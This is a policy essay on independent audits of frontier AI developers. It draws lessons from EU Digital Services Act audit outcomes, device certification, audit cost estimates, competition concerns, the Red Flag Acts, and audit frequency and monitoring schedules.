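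Women who relied on the certificate could easily have believed that someone had tested the implants, although the certifier had mainly checked documents. The Illinois audit could create the same misunderstanding. Auditors there have no explicit right to test the model, so the invented developer could show its auditor perfect test logs for a filter it had switched off for its largest customer.

The obvious remedy is unannounced testing of the product on sale. Since 2021, EU law has required notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. An AI auditor could do this more cheaply by opening ordinary customer accounts and sending a few hundred dangerous requests at random times. The developer might recognise the pattern and block the accounts, and the auditor would have to handle the answers securely. Tests from customer accounts would also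 miss models that the developer uses only internally.

An audit that gives false assurance is worse than no audit if it replaces a better check. Suppose 100 models each have one serious hidden fault, and a hospital's own tests would find 50 of these faults. If the hospital relies on audits instead, and they find only 30, then 70 faults go unnoticed rather than 50. If the hospital keeps testing and the two methods fail independently, only 35 go unnoticed. An audit report should therefore state which checks its readers still need to do themselves. Developers may dislike this because caveats make a clean report less useful for selling the product.

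### Europe's audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, requires yearly audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company hires its own auditor. In the first round, published in late 2024, auditors checked 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*).

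KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look severe because one failed obligation usually makes the whole opinion negative. Compact's *From regulation to reality* gives a higher first-round figure, 18 of 19, because it also counts qualified opinions.

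Auditors were much tougher on routine duties than on the largest risks. In 2025 they gave 43% of services a negative opinion on the duty to tell people promptly about decisions on reported content and how to challenge them. Only 5% received a negative opinion on the duty to identify and assess "systemic" risks, such as harm to public health or elections, and auditors reached no conclusion for another 18%. Auditors can easily count late notices, but they have to decide for themselves what a good risk assessment looks like.

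The fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% is weak evidence of improvement. The percentages come from KPMG, which audits some of these platforms itself, and they exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. A platform's record can therefore improve if its auditor stops judging the hardest questions.

This happened at X, formerly Twitter. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, found basic gaps in how X had assessed the risks from its recommendation system, advertising and moderation. In one case X said a separate assessment existed but did not produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks and then replaced FTI with BDO. In 2025 BDO gave no opinion on the obligations that the European Commission was investigating, and it gave no negative opinions on individual obligations.

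BDO was following guidance from a trade group of large audit firms, which advises members not to judge many of the obligations the Commission is investigating. For the same reason, EY skipped 14 provisions, including the main duties on systemic risk, in its first-round audit of Facebook. The auditors say they don't judge these obligations because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them.

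Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for these gaps. He also criticises two other refusals. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, excluded "opinions of legal interpretation", so EY often used the company's own definitions of vague legal terms, such as Facebook's definition of a "timely" response to a complaint as one within 72 hours. Although EY examined parts of YouTube's recommendation system, it gave no "opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on the system's design or operation. EY explained that algorithms can contain errors and biases, but that seems to be a good reason to audit them.

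The third round, in late 2026, had similar gaps. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that, because of investigations, KPMG did not assess TikTok's protection of minors and Deloitte left out seven areas for the shopping site Shein. Several companies also changed how they scored risks, so readers could not easily compare one year with the next.

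The audits have still been somewhat useful. A Commission official told Bertuzzi (2024) that auditors had worked "diligently" in the first round and that many companies were already correcting themselves. The reports also revealed internal rules, such as Facebook's 72-hour rule, which outsiders can now criticise. Some auditors also contradicted their clients. In 2026 FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking every visitor's age, and found that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products worked well enough. KPMG had audited AliExpress in the first round, so changing auditors does not always produce a milder report.

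An AI law could avoid the largest gap by forbidding auditors to leave a developer's duty out of the audit because officials are investigating it. Otherwise an auditor in Illinois might stop judging a developer's safety tests as soon as the attorney general sued over them. To be fair to auditors, the law would have to protect those who reach an honest conclusion that a court later rejects. The drawback for the state is that a developer could use a favourable audit in its defence.

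The regulator could also define vague terms before each round of audits, so that auditors don't borrow the company's definitions. It would need expert staff, and a poor definition would affect every audit at once. According to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026), the Commission began evaluating the whole DSA in December 2026 and hopes to finish by November 2027. Illinois could learn from that evaluation before its own audits begin.

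### What would an AI audit cost?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what a full audit of a frontier developer would cost. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that verifying an ordinary high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €3,000 to €7,500, but that figure is no guide to the cost of examining a whole company that trains frontier models.

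A rough calculation is possible if each specialist costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, and heavy computing costs $67,000 a day, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation:

| | Small audit | Large audit |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists for one year | 6 | 20 |
| Staff | $3.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Days of heavy computing | 10 | 50 |
| Computing | $0.7 million | $3.4 million |
| Total | $3.7 million | $13.4 million |
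| Share of $500 million in revenue | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Share of $20 billion in revenue | 0.02% | 0.07% |

The smaller developer therefore pays about 40 times as large a share of its revenue for the same audit. It could probably afford this, but a fast-growing developer may already be losing money.

Delaying a release for an audit could cost a developer as much as the auditor's fee. If a new model would bring in $100 million a year, a two-week delay would cost about $3.8 million in sales. The developer may also lose customers to a rival that releases first. Illinois does not make developers wait for an audit before releasing a model, so these costs would arise only under a stricter law.

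### Do the leading laboratories gain from audits?

The newsletter AI Central argues that the largest AI companies support safety rules because smaller rivals would find them harder to afford. The six companies that signed the White House accord already have internal safety teams, outside evaluations and board committees. If Congress turned the accord into law, those companies would in effect have written rules they already met, while smaller competitors, including developers of open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), would have to start from scratch. AI Central says that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, also sees the companies' safety campaign as a way to keep out competitors. David Sacks, while advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of a similar strategy in October 2025.

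The American meat industry provides a precedent. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 student law review article, describes how the largest meatpackers first opposed federal inspection. They changed their minds after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* destroyed public trust in their products, and supported the Meat Inspection Act of 1906 once Congress agreed that taxpayers would pay the inspectors. Smaller firms still had to bring their plants up to the new standard, and some historians think this drove many of them out of business.

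The argument is plausible, but a company's motive is weak evidence of whether a law is good. The meatpackers wanted to regain their customers' trust, and the public still had good reason to want clean meat. It makes more sense to look at what a company asks for. One that wanted to exclude rivals would ask lawmakers to cover small developers too and to require the methods it already used. AI Central complains that the accord is weaker than what its signatories had publicly demanded, which would be odd if they wanted rules that hurt their rivals.

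Thresholds are the simplest way to protect competition. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend at least 18% of it on even the small audit, so the Illinois exemption matters a great deal. But it also exempts some capable models. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, used about 3% of the Illinois computing threshold. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, it beat leading models from a few months earlier on a test of general capability. A legislature that wants to protect small developers has to accept that some may build dangerous models without an audit.

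Lighter duties for smaller developers could reduce the risk that audits protect the largest firms from competition. A developer below the revenue threshold might have to pass only one outside test, for whether its model helps with biological weapons, which would cost far less than a full company audit. An open-weight developer would need a different test from a company that runs its own chatbot, because users can remove any filter from an open-weight model. The auditor would have to measure what the model can do without filters before the developer releases the weights. This is fair to people whom downloaders could harm, but some open-weight models would fail the test and never be released.

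Shared funding would help developers just above the threshold, because their larger competitors would subsidise their audits. The common audit fund described earlier would need about $36 million a year. If the covered developers earned $150 billion between them, a charge of 0.024% of revenue would pay for it. A developer with $500 million in revenue would contribute $120,000 instead of an equal share of $6 million. However, as the meatpackers' example suggests, developers would still have to pay for the changes auditors require.

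A new competitor may also struggle to find an auditor. Illinois gives a developer 90 days after it crosses the revenue threshold, and by then its larger rivals may have hired most of the qualified people. Assigning auditors from a common pool would solve this, but with so few specialists, it might leave every developer with a smaller team.

### The red flag laws

Critics of early regulation often cite Britain's Red Flag Acts. The Locomotive Act of 1865 required a crew of three for any self-propelled vehicle on a public road, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. It limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament had steam engines of 12 to 14 tons in mind, some of which had caused fatal accidents, but horse-carriage operators and railway companies had also lobbied for limits on a competitor.

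The rules long outlasted the technology they were written for. In the 1890s the law still classed a one-ton motor car as a "locomotive". An 1878 amendment had relaxed the flag rule, but somebody still had to walk in front of the vehicle. In 1896 Parliament dropped that requirement for light vehicles and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

The Acts' effect on the motor car is less clear. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* repeats the claim that Britain lost its lead over France, Germany and the United States because of a three-decade delay, but does not try to prove it. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in 1886, so the Acts could have held back cars like his for only about ten years. They may have done more damage to steam carriages, which existed for the whole period. The United States had no comparable national law, yet its first company to build petrol cars in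 any number made only 13 in 1896. Britain overtook France in the early 1930s. The Acts probably delayed British motoring, but they can't explain most of the difference between these countries.

Their main mistake was to prescribe one method of staying safe, like the French cloth regulations described earlier. An audit against a developer's own promises goes out of date more slowly because the developer can update those promises, though it can also weaken them.

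Broadly written laws can apply to new technology. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) because it can search the web. The DSA thereby covered a kind of service that did not exist when legislators drafted it, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include yearly independent audits, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

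But broad duties also let DSA auditors avoid hard judgements. A duty to reduce "systemic risks" may still make sense in 30 years, but it gives an auditor little to measure. Anyone could check a speed limit of two miles an hour, even though it was a bad rule. A legislature could put the broad duty in the law and let a standards board set the numbers, which would expire after three years unless the board renewed them. Companies would face some uncertainty about future rules, and lobbyists would get a chance to weaken those rules every three years.

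The thresholds also need updating as training costs fall. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* includes a projection that the cost of a training run with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, so the bill would soon have missed models it was meant to cover. Under the bill, a government agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the monetary one.

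### How often should the auditor come?

A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's practices than its individual models. Suppose a developer replaces its model every four months. If an auditor starts work on the day of a release, takes three months and needs another month to publish, the report appears just as the model is replaced. Findings about who can copy the weights, or whether staff run the tests the company promised, would probably remain useful for longer because a company's practices change more slowly than its models.

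*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, an essay on a European Commission discussion site, objects more broadly that inspection finds defects without preventing them. It draws on W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who told Japanese manufacturers in 1950 to stop depending on inspection for quality. The essay argues that AI makes this problem worse because a new model can reach hundreds of millions of users within months. The writer is promoting his own technique for building safer models, but Deming's point is a good one. It gives auditors a reason to examine how a company trains its models and responds to failures, as well as to test the results. Testing is still needed because nobody yet knows how to build models that cannot fail.

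A law could also require an audit after any major change. The DSA similarly requires a platform to reassess its risks before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them, but nobody defined "critical". TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU after it overlooked this step. Albert found that at least three first-round auditors advised platforms to write clearer policies on when to reassess, but did not identify any particular feature that should have triggered a new assessment.

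An AI law should therefore use triggers that an auditor can check. These might include a replacement filter, a new ability to act (such as controlling a computer), or 10% more training since the last audit. The law would have to count training cumulatively, because ten updates of 3% each add up to about 34%. Even so, developers would design some updates to stay just below the limit. A developer that made six qualifying changes a year, each requiring a two-week check, would spend 12 weeks waiting. Letting it release the new version to a small group of customers during the check would reduce the delay but would expose the public to a little more risk.

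Continuous monitoring would catch changes that nobody reports. Suppose an outside team reviews 200 dangerous requests a day, drawn at random from those that real users send. With a filter that misses 3.8%, the team would normally see about eight failures a day. If engineers relaxed the filter so that it missed 10%, the team would see about 20 and know within a day or two that something was wrong. A yearly audit would come about six months after the change, on average.

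At five minutes per request, this would take about three full-time reviewers, who would cost little compared with the audit itself. The larger drawbacks are the losses of privacy and security that come with sampling real conversations. The software that picks out dangerous requests would also miss some, and the team would learn almost nothing about a theft of the weights or a model used only inside the company.

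The three schedules therefore suit different kinds of evidence. A legislature could require a yearly audit of the company's practices, a shorter check of the model after each major change, and daily monitoring of the few controls that produce enough data. If it could afford only two, it should probably drop daily monitoring for small developers first, because they have fewer users and the fixed cost would burden them most.
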